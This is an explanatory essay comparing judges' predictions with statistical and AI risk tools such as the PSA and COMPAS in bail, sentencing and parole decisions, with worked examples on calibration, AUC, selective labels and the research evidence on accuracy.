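# Human Judgement and AI in Criminal Justice Decisions: Numerical Prediction and Predictive Fact-Finding

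## Predictions in bail, sentencing and parole decisions

Many decisions in criminal justice depend on predictions about what a person will do. A judge setting bail has to estimate whether the defendant will return to court, and a parole board whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released. American officials have used formal risk assessments for this since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from about 2019. For decades those assessments were the opinions of psychologists, social workers and probation officers. Statistical tools came later, followed by AI systems that can read a case file.

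Whether a person or an AI system should make such a prediction may depend on the evidence it is based on. Numerical prediction, or data-crunching, means estimating the chance of a recorded outcome by comparing the recorded facts of a case with those of many past cases. Predictive fact-finding means judging what will happen in one case from mostly non-numerical evidence, such as testimony, messages or a release plan. A judge or parole board may need to do both in a single hearing.

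The defendant in a hypothetical bail hearing is a 23-year-old man charged with assaulting his partner, who is the main witness. Court records show that he missed two court dates last year in a shoplifting case, which the prosecutor later dropped. The file contains several messages from his phone threatening her if she talks to the police, and a statement from a neighbour who says she heard him shouting threats through the door. His lawyer says he will stay with his brother across town.

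A judge deciding whether to grant bail to a man charged with assault has to predict whether he will miss court. Courts have recorded whether thousands of earlier defendants with similar records turned up, so in principle the judge could base this prediction on how often they didn't. The judge also has to predict whether he will threaten a witness. The useful evidence for that is specific to the case, such as the wording of messages, a neighbour's credibility and whether his plan to stay at his brother's flat is real. Even with both predictions, the judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies detaining someone who hasn't been convicted of the assault. That is an evaluative judgement about what ought to be done. Two judges who both put the danger at 20% can disagree about whether it justifies detention without either making a factual mistake.

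### What officials predict at each stage

Prediction starts before bail. When prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, they consider, among other things, whether the witnesses are likely to be credible in court and whether the court is likely to convict. Some offices also make forecasts about the suspect. District attorneys in Chicago and New York used predictive models to concentrate on high-risk people, according to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, an explainer from about 2020.

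When deciding on bail, a judge or magistrate predicts whether the defendant will come to court and whether police will arrest him for a new offence in the weeks or months until the case ends. A sentencing judge looks years further ahead and predicts what the offender will do after punishment and supervision are over, then weighs that prediction against matters that don't involve prediction, such as how much punishment the crime deserves. A parole board predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend or break the conditions of release, and does not need to consider whether he would turn up for a court date.

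These differences matter more because agencies don't always keep each tool to its original purpose. The Appeal reports that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed its COMPAS tool to help corrections departments manage cases, and that courts later used it for sentencing. A tool that estimates the chance of an arrest within two years is not much use for assessing risk in the three months before a trial. In 2026, California's technology department listed COMPAS as one of six "high-risk" automated systems in state use, and the state's prison department has used it for at least a decade to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

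### How the PSA and COMPAS turn facts into scores

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical model that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, is one of the simplest. Its designers analysed 1.5 million cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and kept the nine facts that best predicted reoffending or missing court after release, according to the Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The nine are age at arrest, a violent current charge, a charge already pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and an earlier sentence to jail or prison.

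Each fact earns points, and different facts count towards different outcomes. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes the tool's manuals, lists four facts for the missed-court score, seven for the new-arrest score and five for the new-violent-arrest score. Software converts the totals for missed court and new arrest to scales from 1 to 6, and the total for violent arrest to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid courts to merge the three results into one number. This seems sensible, because a text-message reminder might prevent a missed court date but would not protect a frightened witness.

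The definitions in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) show how the man in the invented hearing would be scored. His two missed dates put him in the top band for that item, "two or more", and they count even though the prosecutor dropped the case. At 23, he falls into the oldest of three age bands. The assault counts as a violent charge if it is on the local list of violent offences. If he says he was in hospital on one of the missed dates, that date still counts because staff may use only administrative records, not what he tells them, though they can pass his explanation on to the judge.

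The form has no place for the messages, the neighbour's statement or the brother's flat. The violence flag also does not match the judge's question about the witness, because it concerns the chance of an arrest for any violent offence against anybody. A threat that the partner is too scared to report would never enter the data as an outcome. Brookings also pointed out that tools of this kind estimate what a person will do if a court releases him without support. The judge wants to know what he will do under particular conditions, such as an order to stay away from the partner.

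Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA has to write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that pairs scores with conditions of release. Judges can depart from the matrix (an "override"), so the scores do not determine their decisions.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, needs far more input. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), it takes 137 variables from a questionnaire, including one on how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The score for violent reoffending is still only a weighted sum. Northpointe published the formula, without the weights, in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Being older, or having been older at first arrest, lowers the score. Past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with work or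 schooling raise it.

The software then ranks the total against a comparison group of other offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. A decile of 4 means that about 30% of the comparison group scored lower and about 60% scored higher. Northpointe labels deciles 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Because a COMPAS score is a rank, a decile of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

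Age can outweigh a violent record in these predictions. The guide describes a hypothetical man with arrests for two assaults, domestic violence, a violent property crime and a weapons offence. His history of violence is in the top decile, but his predicted risk of new violence is only in decile 3, largely because he is 51 and was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his predicted risk would be in decile 8.

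COMPAS and the PSA also treat the current offence differently. The PSA counts it, but Northpointe left it out of the COMPAS violence score because its research had found that a current violent offence did not help predict violence in general. In the invented case, the alleged assault would therefore add points on the PSA but not to the COMPAS violence score, though the designers had different populations and outcomes in mind. Northpointe advised staff to use a separate specialised tool for domestic assault, because the details of that offence do help predict another. It also warned that its scales identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. It expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and said they should override it in those cases.

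Outsiders cannot check the calculation. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from records in Broward County, Florida, and found that the score did not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to Northpointe's documentation. Each extra year appeared to lower the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by 0.021 after 50. They could not confirm this without access to the company's model.

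Neither tool is a modern machine learning system. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that most tools in use also rely on older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and its designers seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers for easy scoring. The one exception the review identified is a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Machine learning may be rare here partly because its largest gains come with text, audio and video, while risk scores usually use a short list of facts: age, charges, criminal record and perhaps employment.

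### Thresholds, errors and ranking

Some tools produce a probability. Others produce a rank or a point total, which is useful only once somebody knows the rate of bad outcomes that goes with it. In an invented example, a court releases 100 defendants after a tool has given each one a probability of missing court.

| Score | Defendants | Missed court | Attended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
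| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

This tool is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted rate matches the actual rate in every row. For example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% missed court.

To act on the scores, a court needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a person as high risk. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag 20 people, 12 of whom missed court. The other eight, who turned up, are false positives. The 14 people who missed court without being flagged are false negatives. If the court lowers the threshold to 20%, the false negatives fall from 14 to 5 and the false positives rise from 8 to 29. The court can't calculate which threshold is better. Someone detained because of a false positive can lose a job, while a false negative can leave the court without a defendant, so the court has to decide how many false positives to accept to avoid one false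 negative.

The percentage of correct predictions does not show this trade-off, and it can make a useless tool look accurate. The 50% threshold gets 78 of the 100 people right, but a court that flagged nobody would still get 74 right.

For that reason, researchers often report the AUC, or area under the curve, which does not depend on any threshold. For reoffending, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. It can be calculated the same way for missed court dates. In the table, 26 people missed court and 74 attended, which makes 1,924 possible pairs of one person from each group. The person who missed court has the higher score in 1,197 pairs, and the scores tie in 510. The AUC is therefore (1,197 + 255) / 1,924, or about 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

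AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. If a programming error halved every score in the table, the AUC would stay at 0.75, but people with a score of 30% would in fact miss court 60% of the time. A tool that gave all 100 people a score of 26% would be perfectly calibrated across the group but have an AUC of 0.5. A court needs to know about both ranking and calibration, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

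That omission can mislead a judge. The US federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20% of people in the highest group pick up a new charge while on release, but a judge could naturally read level 5 as something like an 80 to 100% chance of trouble.

### Three questions about any tool

A tool with a good AUC may still lack information about a case that the judge has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use Y for the outcome, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction, and X for the recorded facts available to both the tool and the judge. U is private information, meaning relevant facts available only to the judge, and ε is noise, meaning cues that draw the judge's attention but carry little or no information. The tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the functions that turn information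 into a forecast. The judge's decision, D, depends on more than the forecast, since a sentence may also reflect retribution or deterrence.

In the invented hearing, X includes the defendant's age, his charge and his two missed court dates. U includes the messages, the neighbour's statement and the plan to stay with his brother. His slouch in the dock and the judge's tiredness at the end of a long list of cases are probably part of ε.

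I say "probably" because a judge can mistake ε for U. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class expressions of remorse as private information (U) and demeanour as noise (ε), yet judges mostly infer remorse from demeanour. Having more information than the tool helps only judges who can tell which parts of it are informative. What counts as private also depends on the tool. The threatening messages belong to U when the alternative is the PSA, which does not record them, but they would belong to X for a system that reads text.

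Y also needs careful interpretation because it records what officials noticed. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, so a tool can predict Y well but predict crime less accurately. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because courts record them regardless of what the police do.

With this notation Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that debates about risk scores often run together:

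- Does the tool predict? This compares f(X) with Y.
- Does it beat the judge? This compares the errors in f(X) with the errors in g(X, U, ε).
- Does it improve the judge's decisions? This compares D when the judge has the tool's advice with D when the judge works alone.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A tool can predict better than chance but worse than judges, or predict better than judges but change nothing because they ignore it. It can also do harm even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose the man in the invented hearing gets no violence flag, and the tool is right that people with his record are rarely arrested for a new violent offence. A judge who took this as reassurance that the man's partner was safe, and skimmed the messages, would make a worse decision than without the tool.

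## How numerical prediction differs from predictive fact-finding

In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, numerical prediction means estimating the probability of the outcome Y, given the recorded facts X, from many past cases in which officials recorded both. The simplest method is to find every past defendant whose recorded facts match the current defendant's and count how many missed court. But exact matches become rare as officials record more facts. If a parole board notes whether each of 21 facts is present or absent for each prisoner, about 2.1 million combinations are possible. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had records of only 3,000 Illinois parolees for a study published in 1928. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes his solution. He took 21 factors, such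 as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of the factors present in each case were ones that experts considered favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. He could then compare prisoners with the same count even if their records differed.

Predictive fact-finding starts from one case. The official first makes findings about the past and present, such as whether the defendant wrote the messages, whether he meant them and whether he knows where the witness is staying. The official then uses general beliefs about how people behave to make a forecast from those findings. An experienced judge has probably drawn these beliefs from earlier cases, so this too is prediction from experience. But nobody recorded the evidence in those cases in a common form, and often nobody found out what happened afterwards.

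Some arguments for AI in the courts overlook this difference. Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs, in *A Framework for the Efficient and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reason that criminal justice consists largely of predicting human behaviour, that modern AI predicts best from data about earlier decisions, and that criminal law is therefore particularly well suited to it. Their examples include a bail judge's forecast of whether a defendant will return for trial, but also a magistrate's estimate of whether a search will turn up contraband, which concerns what is in the house now rather than what anyone will do. Their conclusion is plausible for the bail forecast, because courts keep data on whether defendants return, but it does not follow for every prediction an official makes.

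### Five tests for a numerical question

A question suits numerical prediction to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. Somebody has defined the outcome in advance, and officials record whether it happens. "Missed a scheduled hearing" passes, but "did badly on bail" does not.
2. Many past cases contain the same recorded inputs as the new case.
3. The outcome is common enough for the past cases to include plenty of examples of it.
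4. Officials can find out whether the outcome happened whatever they decided.
5. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome stays roughly the same from year to year and from place to place.

The table applies these tests to six predictions that officials make. The entries are judgements because nobody has the data needed to settle several of the questions.

| Prediction | Defined and recorded | Shared inputs | Common enough | Visible whatever was decided | Stable |
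| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed court date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Any re-arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Killing by a partner | Yes | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Threats to a named witness | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Parolee's release plan will hold | Not as asked | Partly | Probably | No | Partly |
| Jury would convict | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

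Courts cannot always check whether a prediction was right, even for an outcome as simple as a missed court date. A man in jail awaiting trial cannot skip a hearing, so the court never learns what he would have done if released. Because officials can observe misconduct on release only for people who were released, a tool built from their records is likely to be less reliable for people like those judges detain than for people like those they release. This is known as the selective labels problem.

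Re-arrest has the same weakness, and it also depends on what the police do. If they double their patrols in one district, re-arrests there may rise even if offending does not. A previously accurate tool would then underestimate re-arrests, though it might still predict crime accurately.

Killings by partners are much better recorded than most crimes, but they are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 men charged with assaulting a partner goes on to kill her. A dataset of 10,000 such cases would contain about ten killings, which is too few to show reliably which facts distinguish the killers. Even with an excellent tool that flagged 90% of the future killers and only 10% of the other men, fewer than one in 100 of the men flagged would kill. Rarity is just as much of a problem for a judge, who will have seen far fewer cases.

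The most frightening threats to a witness may go unreported, so a model trained on recorded threats would classify successful intimidation as good behaviour. The model's inputs are also a problem, because the meaning of a message can depend on what happened between two people a month earlier. Detaining a defendant doesn't settle whether intimidation can be observed, since he can still phone the witness from jail or send a friend.

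The question "Will the release plan hold?" is too vague for anyone to count how often the answer is yes. It could mean that the parolee still lives at the agreed address after six months, that he still has the job, or only that he is not back in prison. Once a parole board chooses one of these outcomes and records it, part of the question becomes a matter of numerical prediction. The board would still have to judge whether the relative who offered him a room is sincere, and how long the offer will last.

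The last row concerns charging. In England and Wales, prosecutors must normally be satisfied there is a "realistic prospect of conviction" before they charge a suspect. Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, this means an objective, impartial and reasonable jury, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. Courts record thousands of verdicts, but only in cases that prosecutors chose to charge. Also, no database has a standard entry for how a witness will stand up to cross-examination.

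Verdicts are also the wrong outcome to train a model on, because the Code refers to a reasonable jury and real juries may not be reasonable. If juries tended to disbelieve a certain kind of complainant for bad reasons, a model could predict the resulting acquittals accurately and still give the prosecutor the wrong answer. When deciding whether to charge, the prosecutor must therefore judge how a jury ought to reason, even before considering whether a trial would be in the public interest.

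### Past facts and future chances

Predictive fact-finding resembles a trial in that both rely on testimony and other evidence about particular people, but a jury deciding guilt must determine whether something already happened. English civil law explicitly distinguishes between past and future events. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), a House of Lords case about damages, Lord Diplock said that a court deciding what did happen uses the balance of probabilities, and "anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain", while a court assessing what will happen must estimate the chance and reflect it in the award. According to *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009), chances "just do not matter" for past events but are "all-important" for future losses.

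One of the judges in *Gregg v Scott*, a later case, gave the example of a worker's damaged hand that might develop osteoarthritis. If the court is 51% sure that the employer caused the injury, the worker has proved it, but for a 20% chance of osteoarthritis he gets only about a fifth of what the osteoarthritis would cost him. Criminal courts demand much stronger proof of guilt, but the result is still all or nothing, so a jury that is 70% sure cannot partly convict a defendant.

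In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Leggatt (2023) explained why the law treats past and future events differently. Whether a past event happened is no longer a matter of chance, though evidence can support it more or less strongly. He thought there was rarely a rational basis for putting a number on that support. Courts do estimate the chances of future events, even without statistics, as when they reduce a divorce award to account for the chance that the recipient will remarry. So a judge who puts the risk of witness intimidation at 20% without a dataset is following a practice familiar to lawyers, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

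An official who predicts from disputed evidence has to combine the two kinds of probability, which is easy to get wrong. Leggatt discussed a family court case about whether somebody had switched off a baby's oxygen supply. For illustration, the judge put the probability that the tap was turned off at 55% and, if it was, the probability that a nurse did it by accident at 60%. A court that first found as a fact that the tap was turned off would then blame the nurse, although that explanation had a probability of only 33%.

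The same thing can happen with a forecast. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a defendant sent a threatening message. She puts the risk to a witness at 50% if he did and 10% if he didn't, which makes the overall risk 34%. If she follows the rule for past facts and treats it as certain that he sent the message, she will put the risk at 50%.

Whether a question concerns the past or the future does not determine whether the evidence on it is numerical. Leggatt gave his audience an example of statistical evidence about a past event. He asked them to imagine that a blue bus had negligently run somebody down, and that the only evidence of who ran the bus was that the defendant ran 80% of the town's blue buses. About two thirds thought this was enough to prove the claim and a third did not. *'Chance Would Be a Fine Thing'* (Hamer, 1999) also uses "predictive" for hypothetical questions about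 the past, such as what would have happened if a defendant had not broken a duty. What a detained man would have done on bail is a question of that sort, and no later event will answer it.

### Dangerousness as something a jury finds

Texas went further than asking judges to estimate risks. After a capital murder conviction, it required the jury to find, beyond reasonable doubt, whether there was "a probability that the defendant would commit criminal acts of violence" and be a continuing threat to society. In the US Supreme Court's *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), a 22-year-old man sentenced to death for murdering a ten-year-old girl argued that nobody could predict this and that the question was too vague to mean anything. The jury had heard non-numerical evidence at his sentencing. Several witnesses described his bad reputation, and his father replied that his son had always worked and helped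 to support the family.

The court upheld the sentence. Three justices accepted that predicting behaviour was difficult but said it was not impossible, and pointed out that judges and parole authorities did it all the time. They wrote that the important thing was for the jury to have "all possible relevant information about the individual defendant".

This question would do badly on the five tests. The Texas courts had not yet defined "criminal acts of violence" or "continuing threat to society", and the question set no time limit. An execution also makes the answer impossible to check. The standard of proof is puzzling too, because jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt of "a probability" and the statute did not say how large it had to be.

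The procedure also mixed prediction with evaluative judgement. If the jury answered yes to this question and the statute's other questions, the judge had to impose a death sentence, so jurors were never separately asked whether the defendant deserved to die. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dealt with this by letting them consider mitigating circumstances, including his age and any duress, when they assessed his dangerousness. But a reason for mercy can also be a reason to expect more violence. A jury might blame a young man less because of his age, while a tool such as COMPAS would rate him a higher risk for the same reason.

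In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered expert evidence on the same Texas question. Two psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot testified, in answer to hypothetical questions, that he would probably be violent again. One said he was "100% sure". The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot's argument that psychiatrists could not make such predictions reliably. The majority cited a 1981 review by John Monahan, which concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence among institutionalised mentally ill people with a history of violence. It still allowed the testimony, reasoning that the defence could call its own experts and the jury could sort reliable opinions from unreliable ones.

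A prediction that is wrong two times in three can still be useful, for example if 5% of a population will be violent and an expert can pick out a group in which a third will be. But such a prediction is far from certain, and Barefoot's jury, which heard "100% sure" and no opposing expert, had little help in seeing that. The court decided that the Constitution allowed jurors to hear this evidence and make the prediction. It did not find that they were good at predicting, and it had no reason to consider whether a formula could make the prediction instead.

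### The argument that a person must decide

Jurors and judges can take in testimony, and a nine-item form cannot. It is tempting to conclude that predictions based on testimony belong to people. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some predictions in criminal justice depend on evidence that does not arrive as numbers.
2. A formula can use this evidence only after somebody has coded it, meaning turned it into categories or numbers.
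3. Coding loses information that matters to the prediction.
4. A person can use the uncoded evidence and will predict more accurately as a result.
5. Whoever predicts more accurately should make the decision.

The claim that some evidence is not numerical is hard to dispute. The claim that somebody has to code it is true of the PSA and COMPAS, but less clearly true of language models, which convert text into numbers without anyone choosing the categories. The step from prediction to decision is doubtful because a court could leave the forecast to whichever is more accurate, a human or an AI, and still have a judge decide how much risk to accept. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine who makes the decision.

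Most of the disagreement is about coding, and it goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl treated gathering information and combining it as separate steps. Perhaps only a person can notice that a prisoner seems evasive about where he will live, but that doesn't mean she should also decide in her head how much this matters compared with his age and record. She could rate his evasiveness on a scale and let a formula weigh it against them. Grove and Meehl therefore define the two methods by how they combine data, not by where the data come from, so either method can use interview ratings and nurses' notes.

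A formula can work with impressions as well as objective facts. In 1941, Wittman published a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items were all rated from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some were fairly objective, such as how long the illness had lasted, while others were as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The scale combined the ratings using fixed weights, chosen by judgement in the light of earlier studies, and its predictions were more accurate than the psychiatric staff's. This is one old hospital study, so we can learn little from it about threats to witnesses.

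A court could try something similar with threatening messages. Judges would rate each message on the same few scales, such as how specific the threat is, whether the sender has carried out earlier threats and whether he can reach the recipient. A formula would combine the ratings, so cases with the same ratings would always get the same forecast. Burgess's count shows that the formula would not need weights estimated from past outcomes. The court would still need outcome data to check whether the formula worked, and those data would omit unreported threats.

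### What coding leaves out

The usual reply to Meehl is that reducing evidence to ratings loses some of its meaning, which is certainly true in some cases. "See you on Sunday" looks harmless on a scale of how explicit a threat is, but it looks threatening if the sender beat the recipient last Sunday. A form that records the message and the earlier assault separately could fail to capture the connection. Designers can add a box for the combination only if they think of it beforehand.

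They also cannot list every fact that might matter. Meehl himself recognised this in what psychologists now call the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In a bail case, the equivalent might be that the witness has moved abroad or that the defendant has had a stroke. A person can recognise that such a fact matters without having seen a similar case.

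Designers could try to avoid the loss by asking the judge for a broader rating, such as "How dangerous is this man to this witness, from 0 to 10?", which would let her take everything into account. But she would then have already combined the evidence herself, and the formula would only be processing her prediction. Meehl's distinction between gathering and combining evidence is therefore clearest when the ratings are narrow, which is also when coding is likely to lose the most information.

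None of this proves that people predict better from uncoded evidence. Coding also removes information that should be removed, such as the impression a defendant makes by slouching. A judge who spots one real "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the formula, may also override good forecasts because of facts that seem decisive but predict nothing. We have to measure whether the information she gains outweighs the errors she adds. In most of the comparisons Grove and Meehl collected, the person had more information than the formula and still did no better.

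### A difference of degree

Numerical prediction and predictive fact-finding differ in degree, because evidence can be coded more or less fully and a question can pass some tests but not others. If a parole board defines what it means for a release plan to work and records the results for ten years, whether a plan will work becomes a question better suited to numerical prediction. A change in policing can make re-arrest less suited to it. Prediction differs in kind, however, from value judgements and from findings about the past. A court could not work out how much risk justifies detention from any amount of data about what defendants do, and a forecast of 30% is not a weak finding that something happened.

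Rare outcomes and outcomes that detention prevents will remain difficult to predict, for people as well as formulas, however well officials code the evidence. When a question fails the tests, a person's accuracy is as difficult to check as a formula's. A judge who has detained a hundred men to protect witnesses, for example, has never found out how many of them would have approached a witness. The difficulty of building and checking a formula is therefore not in itself a reason to trust a person instead, though it is sometimes taken as one.

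## Numerical prediction: are algorithms more accurate than judges?

Whether a defendant will return to court comes closest to passing the five tests for a numerical question, so if an algorithm should answer any question in criminal justice, it is probably this one. Even here, someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate than the judge it would replace, which is difficult because judges rarely record their predictions.

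### Formulas against professionals

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with professionals, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professional in 6% to 16%. The remaining studies found little difference, and were about as common as those that clearly favoured the formula.

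Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in 2006 and also found that statistical methods did better. They judged the formulas "clearly superior" for violence and other crime, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020).

In one study, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend, in 1977 and 1978. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that, twenty years later, the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants had done was only about 0.2. If half the defendants reoffended, and the judges' ratings followed equally wide bell curves for those who reoffended and those who didn't, that correlation would correspond to an AUC of about 0.61.

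Risk assessment tools seem to do better than that, but not by much. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than tossing a coin, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who report both sets of figures, conclude that the evidence cannot show which tools are the most reliable or how well a tool would work somewhere new.

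These numbers are modest. A tool with an AUC of 0.73 gives a randomly chosen reoffender a lower risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 27% of the time. The invented tool described earlier had an AUC of 0.75, at the top of the range for large studies, but with a threshold of 50% it missed more than half of the people who failed to come to court.

Newer methods may improve on this. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) proposes a machine learning tool based on the Police National Computer, which records convictions throughout the UK, and argues that such tools predict reoffending better than conventional ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence for that claim, and in 2026 they still took their main accuracy figures from reviews published in or before 2022.

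### Online volunteers against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment that seemed to show that COMPAS was no more accurate than members of the public. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The volunteers, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

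Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Dressel and Farid had told the volunteers after each answer whether they were right, so they could learn as they went. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them useful. And 48% of the defendants had been re-arrested, so someone who expected about half to reoffend would be close to the actual rate.

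Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They gave feedback to a random subset of the group and added cases in which reoffending was less common. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants. "Simple model" is a logistic regression they fitted to the same facts the volunteers saw.

| Outcome | Share re-arrested | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Simple model |
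| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any re-arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Re-arrest for violence | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback made people's predictions of violence much more accurate. Without it, they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare violent re-arrest was. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody would be re-arrested for violence.

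A better test is whether people can pick out the defendants who are most likely to reoffend. Lin and colleagues tested this with records from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool used by probation services that covers factors such as drinking, work and friends. They gave some volunteers descriptions containing ten of these factors, and no feedback. In one group of people on probation, the half that these volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison, compared with about 50% for a half picked at random. The riskiest half contained 74% when rated by the LSI-R and 80% when rated by the researchers' own model. In a second group, from another state, the figures were closer, at 57% for the volunteers, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

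The volunteers did about as well with the extra facts as without them, whereas the model did better with them. This counts against the view that people should make predictions because they can take more into account.

Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that judges and probation officers build up knowledge over years of work, so volunteers who get feedback may be a fair stand-in for them. But officials often don't find out what happened in their old cases, which weakens this argument. A sentencing judge may never hear of the defendant again, and will not learn the outcome within seconds, as the volunteers did.

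The argument about feedback has probably had too much attention, though. In the repeat of Dressel and Farid's experiment, people without any feedback still got 62% right, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think feedback probably explains why the original volunteers did so well. It seems more important that people were given few facts and that nearly half the defendants were re-arrested. A person can weigh a defendant's age and number of past offences about as well as a formula can when those two facts contain most of the useful information, but the formula has a clear advantage when ten or more facts matter or the outcome is rare.

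Neither experiment tested judges, and neither included the irrelevant or contradictory material found in real case files. Lin and colleagues expect such material to make people less accurate. They suggest that courts could ask judges to record their estimates and then tell them the outcomes. In their experiments, such feedback corrected people's tendency to overestimate risk. They are less hopeful that it would help judges distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

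### New York's bail judges and the people they jailed

To compare an algorithm with real judges, researchers have to work from the judges' decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt. It used data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a pretrial release decision. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a released defendant would miss court. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

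Because of selective labels, researchers can't let the model choose whom to release and then count how many missed court. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the data don't show whether those people would have missed court. It isn't safe to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. A judge may have jailed one of two men with identical records because he said in court that he was leaving town, and the data wouldn't show that.

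Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigned bail judges to shifts by rota, and lawyers had little influence over which judge heard a case, so judges working in the same court at the same times saw similar defendants on average. Yet the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan.

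Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 miss court. Researchers can use the model to identify the ten riskiest defendants among the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten missed court, jailing all ten would have left 80 people on release and 14 missed dates, three fewer than under the strict judge, who released the same number. This comparison uses only the observed outcomes of defendants whom a judge released.

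In the New York data, strict judges drew their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk rather than jailing the next riskiest people. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that if these judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing only about 48% as many extra people. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed court.

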